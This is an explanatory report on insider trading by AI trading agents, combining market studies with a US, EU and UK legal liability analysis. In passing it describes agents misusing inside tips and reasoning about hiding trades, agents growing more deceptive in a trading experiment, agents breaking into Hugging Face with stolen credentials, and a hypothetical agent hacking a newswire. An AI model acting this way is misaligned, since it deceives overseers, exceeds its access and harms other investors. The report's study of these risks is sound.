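US companies usually publish their quarterly earnings after the stock market closes at 4 p.m., but they upload the press release to a newswire several hours earlier. Between 2010 and 2015, Russian and Ukrainian hackers broke into the three largest newswires, copied the waiting releases and sold them to traders. Some traders sent the hackers lists of the companies whose releases they wanted. The traders took positions in the afternoon and closed them the next day. Dorozhko had traded the same way in 2007 on one company's figures, but this group made more than $100 million. On October 17, 2013, for example, they bet on Align Technology when its shares cost less than $46, and the shares closed at $57.98 the next day.

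*Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022) used the thefts as a natural experiment. A company typically uses only one newswire, and the hackers kept gaining and losing access. For instance, they could read releases at Marketwired from 2010 to the end of 2013, but at Business Wire for only half of 2015. The researchers could therefore compare announcements that the hackers could read with those they could not. The version of the paper presented in February 2026 covers 43,687 announcements.

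For an earnings surprise of a given size, the overnight price move was about 15% smaller when the hackers had access, because part of the move had already happened that afternoon. A share that would normally jump 10% overnight would rise about 8.5%. In a 2019 draft, Akey and colleagues also found that afternoon price moves predicted the coming surprise almost three times as strongly when the hackers had access. Morning moves showed no such increase, and most releases had not yet reached the newswires by then, so a coincidence is unlikely.

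The 15% average probably understates the effect when someone does trade. The SEC refused to release the full list of illegal trades, so the average includes many announcements that the hackers could have read but ignored. Among the trades in the SEC's cases, up to half of the news reached the price early. That figure is probably too high, since the authorities likely picked the most blatant trades.

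Other traders added to the price changes caused by the hackers' customers. Professional trading followed small investors' trading more closely on the affected afternoons, which suggests that professionals noticed the unusual orders and copied them. If AI agents watch one another's orders, agents that never saw a secret could similarly copy the trades of an agent that misused it.

These results give only limited support to Manne's argument about accurate prices. The thefts brought news into prices only a few hours sooner, which is probably too little to affect companies' investments. Among larger companies, the shares that the hackers could have traded had reacted just as much as the others by the next day's close.

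### Did other traders pay more?

Akey and colleagues also examined the effective spread, which compares the price traders actually pay with the midpoint between the bid and the ask. It was higher on afternoons when the hackers had access, as the models predict, but only by about 3% of a standard deviation, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between shares. The spread that dealers advertised did not detectably change.

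The two components of the effective spread fit the theory less well. One is price impact, which is how far the price moves against the dealer after a trade, and the other is the realised spread, which the dealer keeps. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, dealers only break even, so informed trading should raise price impact and leave the realised spread at zero. In the newswire data, the realised spread rose, while the average price impact did not detectably change. Other traders paid more, but dealers seem to have kept the extra money instead of using it to cover losses to the hackers' customers. However, Akey and colleagues found that price impact jumped at the moment of the illegal trades in two cases where they knew the exact times.

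Other studies disagree about whether spreads widen at all. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta examined several hundred SEC cases and found that trading was mostly cheaper when illegal insiders were active. Ahern found the opposite when he looked only at short-lived information. The most likely explanation is that an insider with weeks to use a secret can wait for a day when trading is cheap, whereas the newswire traders had only an afternoon to trade.

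Kyle's model predicts that insiders will split their orders to hide them, but nearly 70% of the insiders in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's cases did not. Insiders were more likely to split orders when the legal risk was higher. An AI agent could split its orders with almost no effort, so it might fit Kyle's model better than these people did.

### Can AI traders read each other's secrets?

The benefit that Manne claims for insider trading depends on other traders learning from the insider's orders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tests whether AI agents can learn from each other's trades. Three agents bet on a question such as whether a company's profit will exceed a target. Each has private clues, and all the clues combined determine the answer. The agents take turns trading with an automatic market maker, a program that sets the price by a formula. The price, between 0 and 1, estimates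 the probability that the answer is yes.

In one version, the answer is yes only if all three clues are yes, and they are. Each clue is equally likely to be yes or no, and each agent sees one. The first agent should move the price to 0.25, the chance that the other two clues are also yes. The second agent can infer the first clue from that price and should move the price to 0.5. The third should then move it to 1.

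In practice, the median market of this kind gave the right answer a probability of 0.73. The median was almost 1 in two easier versions and 0.5, no better than a guess, in the hardest. In the hardest version, each agent sees two clues and has to work out the third. The last agent can do this only by considering what the second would have done if the missing clue had been different. Roughly a fifth of all markets went badly wrong, which the medians don't show.

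These results come from 3,500 markets with eight small or older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another 576 markets, run in April 2026, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. These three did better than the first eight in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, although they were less often confidently wrong. Later models may do better in the hardest version too.

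Letting the agents post public comments didn't make prices more accurate. In 99% of markets, the comments were on average shorter than the agents' private notes and differed from them in content. Agents that had read about the results of earlier markets became more deceptive.

A stolen merger plan is simpler than any of these puzzles because one agent holds the whole secret and can move the price alone. The harder puzzles are more like a case where several agents each hold a fragment of confidential information. The price might then not reflect what they jointly know, even while they profit from it. The experiment cannot measure what outsiders would lose, because it has no outsiders and its market maker does not widen the spread to protect itself.

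On real prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet on events like elections and inflation figures, and somebody often knows the answer early. The paper cites a 2024 study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real markets that use the same kind of pricing formula. They identified informed traders by their trading patterns alone. Only this small minority earned the profits that good information should bring, and forecasts were better in markets that had them.

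This supports Manne's claim about accuracy. However, researchers cannot tell from a trading pattern whether the trader is a diligent forecaster or an official who bets on a decision before announcing it. The study therefore does not show how much of the profit came from inside information.

### How much goes undetected

Prosecutions cover only the insiders whom regulators catch. In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) used 453 US cases from 1996 to 2016 to estimate how much insider trading regulators miss. Their model has two linked equations, one for the chance that somebody trades on inside information before an announcement and one for the chance that regulators detect and prosecute that trading. To separate the two chances, they use factors that should affect only one of them. For example, a jump in trading volume just before an announcement may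 alert regulators, but an insider cannot know about it when deciding whether to trade.

They estimate that insider trading occurs before about one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements, and that regulators detect and prosecute about 14% of it. That rate is below the 22.5% needed to deter the $500,000 trade in the earlier example. At 14%, the trade would still earn $170,000 more than the lawful one after the expected sanction. Human insiders also risk prison, which the example leaves out.

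But the estimates are not quite consistent. The model implies that regulators prosecute insider trading in 3–4% of mergers, whereas they actually did so in 5.4%. If insider trading occurs in one merger in five, then regulators caught about 28% of cases, which would be enough to deter the trade in the example. The estimated detection rate for mergers also rose from 5% in 1996 to 30% in 2007, then fell to about 10% during the financial crisis, so a firm that used the 14% average to predict its own risk could be badly wrong.

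Insider trading was also more likely when a merger had more legal and financial advisers, probably because more people knew about the deal. Every AI agent with access to an adviser's mailbox adds to the number of parties with that information.

### Laws that nobody enforces

If regulators miss most insider trading, does banning it achieve anything? In *The World Price of Insider Trading*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) studied all 103 countries that had stock markets. By the end of the 1990s, 87 of them had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. They compared the dates of the laws and first prosecutions with the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares. When the cost of equity is high, companies get less money for each share they sell.

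The cost of equity did not change when countries passed insider trading laws, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. This is the best evidence that investors care about insider trading in particular, rather than dishonesty in general. Its main weakness is that governments choose when to begin prosecuting. A government that starts to prosecute insider trading may be improving its courts and accounting rules at the same time, and statistical controls can only partly account for those reforms.

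In *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) later found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider trading law but did not enforce it. One possible reason is that an unenforced law stops only law-abiding insiders, which leaves the rest with less competition and more time to exploit each secret. The same could happen with AI agents if developers train the reputable ones to refuse inside information and nobody pursues the others.

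A later study, *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness*, covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003. It found that a country's first insider trading prosecution made share prices more informative mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets it made no significant difference, because prices largely lost the information that insiders had been supplying, as Manne would expect. Yet enforcement also made some private information public and so lowered the cost of equity, which suggests that investors valued fairer access even without better prices. The study measures informativeness by how much each share moves independently of the market, and such movements can also be noise.

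Beny (2004), in *A Comparative Empirical Investigation of Agency and Market Theories of Insider Trading*, reports that countries with stricter insider trading laws and enforcement generally had more accurate prices, more liquid markets and more widely spread share ownership. These are only associations, and liquid markets may lead to stricter regulation as well as result from it.

Enforcement also hurts the companies it targets. *Market Reaction to Insider Trading* (Gupta, Patel and Sane, 2026) cites earlier findings that SEC enforcement actions lower share prices by about 0.5%, and that the reputational damage to firms from UK sanctions far exceeds the penalty. For a company worth $1 billion, a 0.5% fall is $5 million, more than twice the $2 million sanction in the example. A listed firm whose agent weighs only the fine would underestimate its potential loss.

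### Trust and owning shares

The cost of equity reflects what investors as a group demand, while household surveys show more directly who stays out of the market. *Trusting the Stock Market* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2008) uses a simple calculation to show that a fairly small suspicion of fraud is enough to keep people out. Suppose $100 in shares grows to $112 on average over a year, and $100 in bonds grows to $105. Someone who sees a probability p of losing everything to fraud expects $112 × (1 − p) from the shares, which is less than $105 if p is above 6.25%.

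To test this, they asked 1,943 Dutch households in 2003 whether most people can be trusted. Those who said yes were 6.5 percentage points more likely to own shares directly, in a sample where only 13.5% did. The difference was about as large among the wealthier half, so it can't be explained only by poorer people being less trusting. The researchers also controlled for risk attitudes and optimism. But the survey compares more and less trusting people rather than following people whose trust changed. The question was also about people in general and did not mention insider trading.

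The calculation gives a very different result for insider trading than for outright fraud. In the dealer example with 20% insiders, an outsider loses $2 on each trade of about $100. Someone who lost that much both when buying and when selling a year later would still earn about 7.6% on the shares, compared with 5% on bonds. The direct loss would not drive this investor away, so insider trading would have that effect only if it made people suspect something worse.

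Giannetti and Wang (2015), in *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation*, studied changes over time by matching 704 US cases of false financial reporting, from 1980 to 2009, with a long-running household survey. A one-standard-deviation increase in the fraud exposed in a state lowered the proportion of its households that owned shares by 1.2 percentage points, from about 31%. Using records from a discount broker, they found that people also sold shares in honest companies, even if they had never owned any in the fraudulent ones.

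Fraud often comes to light in bad economic times, when people may sell shares anyway. To separate the two effects, Giannetti and Wang used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. All its clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to expose old problems, so states with more Andersen clients had more scandals. A typical increase in scandals from this source raised the chance that a shareholding household left the market by 7 percentage points, from an average of 28%. It had no clear effect on how many new households entered. The effect on exits may be smaller in ordinary times, because newspapers were covering corporate fraud unusually heavily after the Enron scandal.

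About a quarter of the 704 cases also involved insider trading, but none involved insider trading alone, so the study cannot show how households react to insider trading by itself. False accounts also cause shareholders large, visible losses, which insider trading usually does not.

In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) studied a fraud even less like insider trading. The money manager Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, until he was exposed in December 2008. The researchers used court records to map more than 10,000 of his victims. Investment advisers with clients in areas with many victims lost more of their business and were over 40% more likely to close. The researchers estimated that the scandal caused $363 billion in withdrawals, and the victims' own losses can explain less than 5% of that. At least 27% of the money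 went into bank accounts. They found no sign that it came back within four years.

The main difficulty is that the fraud came to light in the middle of the financial crisis. Florida, for instance, had many Madoff victims and also a severe housing crash. The researchers controlled for local house prices and checked that affected and unaffected areas had followed similar trends before the fraud was revealed. The national total is less certain than the local differences because it adds up estimates for every adviser.

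### What an AI scandal might do

Judging by these studies, a well-publicised theft by AI trading agents would probably drive away some investors who had lost nothing themselves, but the studies don't give a reliable estimate of how many. The household evidence comes from cases of accounting fraud and stolen savings, the evidence on insider trading comes mostly from comparisons between countries, and all of it concerns wrongdoing by people rather than AI agents.

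Investors may also react to misconduct that costs them nothing. *The impact of international bribery on U.S. household stock investments* found that households bought fewer shares after companies in their state turned out to have paid bribes abroad. Shareholders often gain from bribes that stay hidden, so fear of being cheated does not obviously explain this. The study suggests that moral disapproval may be the reason. If so, news that an AI agent had profited from stolen files could put people off investing even if the loss on each trade was a few cents, though they might disapprove more or less of a machine than of a banker.

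Giannetti and Wang found that the exposure of fraud drove households out of the market, while Bhattacharya and Daouk found that investors accepted lower returns after a first prosecution. Both findings can be true, because a first prosecution shows that the authorities have begun to act, whereas a wave of accounting scandals reveals years of missed wrongdoing. The public reaction to an AI trading scandal may therefore depend on who discovers it. People would be more reassured if a regulator caught an agent within days than if the victim had to work out what had happened by itself, as Hugging Face did.

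After Madoff's fraud was exposed, the advisers who lost the most business were those most like his firm, which pooled clients' money and did no financial planning for them. Advisers who offered planning, and so had more personal contact with clients, kept more of their business. If investors reacted the same way to a scandal at one AI trading service, it would mainly hurt other AI trading services, and many of their customers might go back to choosing their own shares.

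## Legal analysis: who is liable when an AI agent trades

If the agent in the mailbox case buys its 10,000 shares, the SEC cannot sue the agent. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US statute on share trading, applies to "persons", meaning people, companies and government bodies. To punish anyone, the SEC has to show that the investment firm or somebody working there broke the law.

Two other cases raise further problems. In the hacking case, a firm's agent breaks into a newswire without being told to, reads an unpublished earnings report and trades on it. In the retail case, a private customer connects an agent to a brokerage account, and the agent either comes across confidential information or steals it. The same trade might go unpunished in the US but lead to a fine in Europe, because US liability depends mainly on what people intended and European liability mainly on what information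 they possessed.

### Deception and duty in US law

No US statute defines insider trading. The ban rests on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids deceptive devices in connection with buying or selling securities, and on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under it. Manabat's *Artificial Insider*, a May 2026 note in a Georgetown law journal, points out that the rule does not mention insider trading either. The rule forbids schemes to defraud, misleading statements, and conduct that operates as a fraud. Buying shares without explaining why does not violate the rule unless the buyer had a duty to speak.

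Under the "classical" theory, which the SEC first set out in 1961, a company's own insiders owe that duty to its shareholders. They must disclose what they know or abstain from trading. The theory would cover a listed company whose AI agent bought back its shares just before the company published good results. It does not cover the mailbox case, because the investment firm owes no such duty to the target's shareholders. The Supreme Court drew this line in 1980, when it overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer. He had deduced the names of takeover targets from the documents he handled and made about $30,000 by buying their shares. The Court held that he owed no duty to the people who sold to him.

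The misappropriation theory from *O'Hagan* fits the mailbox case better. Under this theory, the firm deceives the client planning the bid, because it promised to keep the client's plan confidential but uses it to buy shares for itself.

The Court added in *O'Hagan* that a trader who tells the source about the intended trade does not deceive the source. Some agents in the merger simulation admitted to their manager that they had used a tip. Those admissions would not help the firm, because somebody would have had to tell the client before the trade.

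### Intent without a person

To establish liability under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must prove scienter as well as a breach of duty. Scienter means an intent to deceive or, in most federal courts, recklessness. Courts usually describe recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger so obvious that the defendant must have known about it. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully.

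The agent may have recognised the merger plan as inside information and reasoned about how to hide the trade. If a human trader had done this, a court would normally attribute the trader's state of mind to the firm, but it is much less clear that a court could do so with software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the purchase is the firm's own act, even if the program's user never expected it. But an instrument has no state of mind to attribute to the firm.

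Each person at the firm accounts for only part of what the SEC must prove. The colleague in the takeover department knew about the plan but did not trade, and the portfolio manager started the agent that traded without knowing about the plan. Courts are generally reluctant to hold a company liable by combining one employee's knowledge with another's innocent act.

The SEC would therefore look for recklessness in how the firm set up the agent. A manager would look reckless for connecting it to the mailbox, knowing that merger plans arrived there, and then giving it a profit target it could not lawfully reach. The SEC would have a weaker case for recklessness if the manager had forbidden the agent to use inside information, tested it, and had no reason to expect takeover documents in a mailbox for brokers' research. After the merger simulations and the attack on Hugging Face, few managers could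 say they had never imagined an agent misusing a secret, and ignorance will be harder to plead as evidence accumulates. But knowing that some agents misuse secrets does not by itself mean that a manager ignored an obvious danger in the firm's own agent.

When an AI agent sells shares, the SEC may not need to prove intent. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids fraud in the offer or sale of securities, and the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that two of its three parts require only negligence. A careless firm might therefore be liable if its agent sold shares before bad news, but not if the agent bought shares before good news. This difference comes from the wording of two statutes from the 1930s, not from how much harm each trade does.

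### What a firm knows

Rule 10b5-1, the SEC's awareness test, depends on what the trader knew at the time of the trade. In the mailbox case, the firm was aware because its employee working on the takeover knew the plan. In the hacking case, only the agent has read the stolen report. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave "aware" no special meaning, and the word ordinarily means having knowledge or being conscious of something. A firm could argue that it was not aware of a document no human there had seen. The SEC could reply that the firm is the buyer and that the system making its decisions had read the report. The SEC's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a firm could otherwise escape the test by leaving all the reading to software.

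Large financial firms almost always have inside information somewhere, so the rule gives them a defence. To use it, a firm must prove that "the individual making the investment decision" was not aware of the information, and that it had reasonable policies to stop such individuals from trading illegally. The usual example of such a policy is an information barrier between the takeover and trading departments.

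When an agent decides the trade, there is no individual decision-maker. Read literally, the rule could therefore deny a careful firm its defence, even if the barrier works perfectly and the agent buys the target's shares because of public research alone. If the barrier fails and the agent reads the merger plan, the firm could argue that the only individual involved was the portfolio manager, who knew nothing about it. That argument would probably fail, because it is not reasonable for a firm's policies to let its trading agent read takeover documents. The SEC could solve both problems by extending the word "individual" to automated systems.

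Another defence protects trades that someone planned before learning the inside information. The plan may use a computer program to set the amount, price and date of each trade, which suits older trading programs that follow fixed rules. Telling an AI agent to make money sets none of these. If the plan leaves the decisions to another person, that person must also be unaware of the inside information when making them. An agent is not a person under the act, but a court would probably be unwilling to let it use inside information that a human in the same role could not.

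### Takeover bids

Six months after Chiarella won his case, the SEC adopted Rule 14e-3, which closed the gap for tender offers (offers by a bidder to buy shares directly from shareholders). Once the bidder has taken substantial steps towards the offer, nobody else may trade on material information about it if they know, or have reason to know, that the information is nonpublic and came from the bidder, the target or someone working for either.

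Rule 14e-3 is probably the SEC's best route in the mailbox case, because the SEC does not have to show that anyone broke a duty, and "reason to know" is far easier to prove than an intent to deceive. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *O'Hagan* as it applied to that case. But the rule covers only tender offers. If the client had planned a merger that needed a shareholder vote, the SEC would have to rely on Rule 10b-5, even though the people who sold to the agent at $40 would have missed the same gain. Rule 14e-3 also has a defence for firms with information barriers, and that defence too refers to the individuals who made the decision.

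### Penalties and supervision

A court can impose the threefold penalty on the trader and can also penalise a "controlling person", such as an employer. The maximum for a controlling person is three times the trader's profit or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set that sum at $1 million, and it has since risen with inflation.

To make an employer pay this penalty, the SEC must show that the employer knew an employee was likely to break the law, or recklessly disregarded that risk, and took no proper steps to prevent it. If the employer is a broker or investment adviser, the SEC can instead show that the firm knowingly or recklessly failed to keep the policies the law requires, and that this failure substantially contributed to the trade.

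These provisions work badly for AI agents because they make a controlling person liable for a violation by another *person*. If the agent is not a person, there may be no violation for which its principal can be liable. Section 20(a) of the 1934 act, which also makes controlling persons liable to investors, has the same gap. In that case, the firm is liable only if it committed a violation itself.

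The duty to keep preventive policies applies even if nobody trades illegally. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers brokers, and Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act covers advisers. Both require firms to write and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of inside information by the firm or people associated with it. In 2020 the SEC fined the investment adviser Ares Management $1 million over weak policies without charging it with insider trading.

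A firm whose policies did not cover its trading agents could face the same charge. The SEC would not need to prove what the agent knew or what anyone intended. But a fine for weak policies may be small compared with the profit on a large trade, and the fine does not compensate the people on the other side of the trade.

### When the agent steals the information

The judges in *SEC v. Dorozhko* thought that posing as somebody else to get into a computer was plainly deceptive, but they were less sure about exploiting a weakness in its code, which might be mere theft. They sent the case back so that the trial court could decide whether the hack in this case had involved deception. Manabat reads the decision too broadly, as holding that the hack itself was enough for securities fraud.

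The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login credentials and exploited software flaws. If agents stole an earnings report by these methods, the fraud case might depend on which method had worked, even though other traders would lose the same amount either way.

Proving intent is also harder than in the mailbox case, because the firm gave its agent access to the mailbox but not to the newswire. Unless someone ignored warnings that the agent broke into computers, there may have been no reckless decision. Intent is easier to prove if a manager discovers the theft and lets the agent keep trading, because a person has then chosen to profit from it.

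Rule 14e-3 might apply if the agent stole a bidder's plans, since the information would have come from the bidder, though without its consent. It would not apply to stolen earnings data. US computer crime law covers the intrusion, but its main provisions also require intentional access.

Manabat adds that courts have used several legal labels to punish people who traded on hacked information, and that defendants who avoid the label "insider trading" can also avoid heavier penalties. He doubts that the SEC would bring a Rule 10b-5 case over an autonomous agent's hack, partly because the agency has said it will concentrate on traditional insider trading. He still expects some liability under the securities laws.

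### Possession and use in Europe

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, bans insider dealing (Article 14) and defines it as using inside information to buy or sell the securities that the information concerns (Article 8). A violation does not require deception or a breach of duty, and the ban applies to companies as well as people. The merger plan easily meets the definition of inside information in Article 7.

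Article 8 also covers cancelling or changing an order that the trader placed before getting the information. This is part of what Manne thought no ban could cover. If the investment firm had already ordered the sale of its shares in the target, its agent could not lawfully cancel the order after reading the plan, but if the firm had only intended to sell, the agent could lawfully decide not to.

Regulators do not have to prove that the information caused the trade. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered a Belgian company that had bought its own shares shortly before publishing news that raised their price. The Court held that an insider who trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it, but may try to prove otherwise. The regulation's recitals now repeat this presumption. In the mailbox case, the firm had the plan and bought the shares,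 so it would have to show that the plan played no part in the purchase, and the agent's own records would probably show that it did.

Article 9 protects companies with information barriers, but its wording creates the same difficulty as the American defence. The company must have effective arrangements to ensure that neither the "natural person" who decided on the trade nor any other natural person who may have influenced it had the inside information. A firm could try to exploit this by having an employee approve each of the agent's trades after seeing only the share's name and price. No natural person involved in the decision would then have the inside information. A regulator could answer that the arrangements were not effective, or that there was an illegitimate reason for the trade, which defeats the defence.

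Article 8 extends liability to any natural person who took part in a company's decision to trade. If the agent decided alone, the company may be the only party liable. EU countries must set the maximum fine for a company at no less than €15 million or 15% of annual turnover, and the UK regulator's fines have no upper limit.

Criminal law is narrower. In the UK, only an individual can commit the crime of insider dealing, and prosecutors must prove that the person knew the information was inside information and came from an inside source. If no human at the firm opened the message, or if those who did had nothing to do with the trade, the firm could face a heavy fine even though nobody had committed the crime.

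The hacking case is less certain. Article 8's clause on information obtained through crime may not apply if no human intended the hack. The regulator would then have to show that the firm knew, or ought to have known, that it held inside information. The firm would know if it read its agent's logs. If it kept no logs, it would argue that it could not have known, and the regulator would probably reply that it should have kept them.

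Under Article 16, brokers and others who arrange or execute trades professionally must look for suspected insider dealing and send the regulator a suspicious transaction report. This duty applies whether a person or a program placed the order, so the regulator may learn of a trade for which nobody is liable.

### A customer's own agent

Suppose a paralegal at a law firm connects an AI agent to her work email so that it can manage her calendar, and to her brokerage account so that it can invest her savings. The agent finds a memo about a client's takeover bid, which she has not read, and buys the target's shares while she is at lunch.

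She owes her employer and its client a duty of confidence, so her account has made the kind of trade that the misappropriation theory forbids. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC would still have to prove that she was at least reckless in connecting both accounts to one agent. But investigators would begin with records of a law firm employee buying shares just before her firm's client bid for them. Her best evidence would be the agent's log, which the developer may hold and which she may never have thought to save. The defences for firms with information barriers would not help her, because neither US nor EU law offers them to individuals.

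If her agent had hacked the newswire instead, she would have had no connection with the information and no obvious reason to expect the theft. She would probably not be liable under US law, and she might keep the profit. The SEC can sometimes recover money from an innocent person who has no right to it, but only if someone else has broken the law.

Section 15(g) requires her broker to prevent misuse by the broker itself and people associated with it, which does not include her. The agent's developer has no such duty unless it is a broker or adviser. The table gives the likely results, though courts have not yet decided any of these kinds of cases.

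| Case | US: Rule 10b-5 | US: Rule 14e-3, tender offers only | EU and UK: civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's agent uses a tip it was handed | Firm liable if someone there was at least reckless | Firm probably liable | Firm probably liable, because the law presumes use |
| Firm's agent hacks and trades | Also depends on whether the hack was deceptive | Firm liable if it had reason to know | Firm liable if it ought to have known |
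| Customer's agent uses a tip from the customer's job | Customer liable if at least reckless | Customer liable if they had reason to know | Uncertain if the customer never opened the message |
| Customer's agent hacks and trades | Customer probably not liable | Customer probably not liable | Customer probably not liable |

### Substitutes for intent

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in a 2026 five-part series that AI agents conflict with a legal system built to establish who decided what, and why. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* summarises the article in the series on what he calls the vanishing defendant. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks whether anything could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

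Hall, quoted by Davis Polk, suggests that the key question will become which system caused the outcome and "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". In the mailbox and hacking cases, the obvious answer is the firm, although the developer built the model. In the retail case, the developer supplied the agent, the broker opened its platform to agents, and the customer connected the agent to the platform. A law based on Hall's question would have to choose among them or divide the liability.

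Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to develop the law case by case, as it did with cryptocurrencies. Legislation would give firms fair warning, but Congress might write detailed rules for products that change within months.

The table supports Hall's argument as it applies to Rule 10b-5, but less so for the rest of the law. Rule 14e-3, the duty to maintain policies, and the European rules can all make a firm liable without proof that anyone intended to deceive. The gap in liability is widest when an agent steals confidential information other than a takeover plan, or trades for a private customer.

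Krook would fill such gaps with strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. He examines five scenarios, mainly under UK law, and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer or a hired human helper would be criminally liable. Of the 20 results, liability is clear in only one, that of a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew or intended, or on whether it was negligent, and in the other nine the party would not be liable. The count shows where the law has gaps, but not how often parties would escape liability because of them.

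His proposal would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. One model he considers is the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. Under such a rule, the firm in the mailbox case would be liable whatever its managers knew or intended, so it would gain nothing by not asking where a profit came from. In the hacking case, a court would have to decide whether it is now common knowledge that agents may break into computers. The incidents of 2026 make it easier to argue that it is.

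Strict liability would be hardest on retail customers, who cannot inspect or retrain the model. It seems fair to make the paralegal return a profit she had no right to, but much less fair to give her a criminal record or a penalty of three times that profit. A rule could take the profit from any principal but penalize only those at fault.

Krook would also hold developers strictly liable for systemic risks, comparing them to chemical companies that pollute rivers. A single trade on a stolen earnings report is not a systemic risk, so in most of the cases here the developer would still pay nothing. He concedes that even developers who try hard have not built models that users cannot trick into misbehaving. Strict liability could therefore punish developers for failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

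For companies, Krook also suggests "systems intentionality", an idea developed by Australian lawyers in which a court infers a company's state of mind from the systems it chose to run. This comes closer to answering Hall's question. A firm that rewarded its agent only for profit, gave it access to takeover mail and never checked its trades would be reckless under this approach, even if no single manager was. The approach would work well in the mailbox case, but it couldn't be used against a private customer. It could also make an unlucky firm look guilty in hindsight, because almost any system seems badly designed once it has failed.

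Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves. If a court banned one copy of an agent, its user could start another, and a ban on the whole model would affect every customer who had done nothing wrong.

### Written policies and human approval

Manabat focuses on what firms can do under the current rules. He considers the existing duties too general and recommends a written policy on AI and insider trading. The policy would require frequent audits, systems that do not train on the firm's data, separate licences for different teams, and human approval of every action an agent selects.

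Separate licences address the mailbox case, since a trading agent that cannot read the takeover department's mail will not find the plan there. In the hacking case, keeping the agent away from live trading and communication tools helps because it then cannot trade or send messages without a person. None of this helps the paralegal, who has no compliance department overseeing her savings, although her employer could forbid staff to connect outside agents to work email.

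Human approval would restore the human decision-maker that current rules assume, but it helps only if the approver can see what the agent relied on. An employee who approves a well-timed trade without seeing the merger plan behind it adds little protection, and could even help the firm claim a defence. Krook warns that people come to rely on the systems they supervise, and that reviewing every decision would greatly slow an agent. A firm that bought an agent for its speed would then lose much of that benefit.

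The policy itself can also create liability. Manabat cites *SEC v. Panuwat*, in which an employee of one drug company traded in the securities of another. His employer's insider trading policy was broad enough to cover trading in other companies, and in a pretrial ruling the court relied partly on that policy as evidence that he owed a duty. A policy on AI could likewise help the SEC show what the people running an agent were supposed to do. That may discourage a cautious firm from writing a detailed policy, but it makes the policy more useful to everyone else.

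Lawyers and auditors also cost money, and Manabat accepts that nobody can count the illegal trades a policy prevents. His main evidence that policies work is that regulators favour them and many companies have them. This is weak support, because companies may adopt them largely to limit their own liability. Directors have a further reason to act, because Delaware law lets shareholders sue them for failing to oversee the company's risks. Such suits rarely succeed, but Manabat thinks boards should already have some system for monitoring AI.

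### What regulators have answered

On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman about trading by AI agents. Their letter followed Robinhood's new tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). They asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also urged the SEC to revisit the problems behind its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025. None of their thirteen questions mentioned inside information, although one was about whether AI models can comply with anti-fraud rules.

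They requested answers by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that in October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that only two of the SEC's five commissioner seats have been filled since October 2. New rules on agents therefore seem unlikely soon.

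FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has been more specific about the risks. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may act beyond what the user authorised or intended, and that their complicated reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. Manabat notes that FINRA's existing rules require brokers to supervise their own trading, including trading that uses AI. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA called on brokers in December 2026 to tighten their controls on AI. Neither warning settles what a broker must do about an agent that belongs to a customer.

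The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave a clearer answer on November 24, when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks.

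This approach fits the mailbox case well, because the firm cannot shift the blame to the developer. In the hacking case, the victim and the regulator also know whom to pursue, though the firm may still dispute that it ought to have known about the theft. To penalise a senior manager for a breach in their area, the FCA generally has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, so the manager's liability is not strict. The burden of this approach falls mostly on smaller firms, which must answer for models they cannot examine as closely as the developers can.

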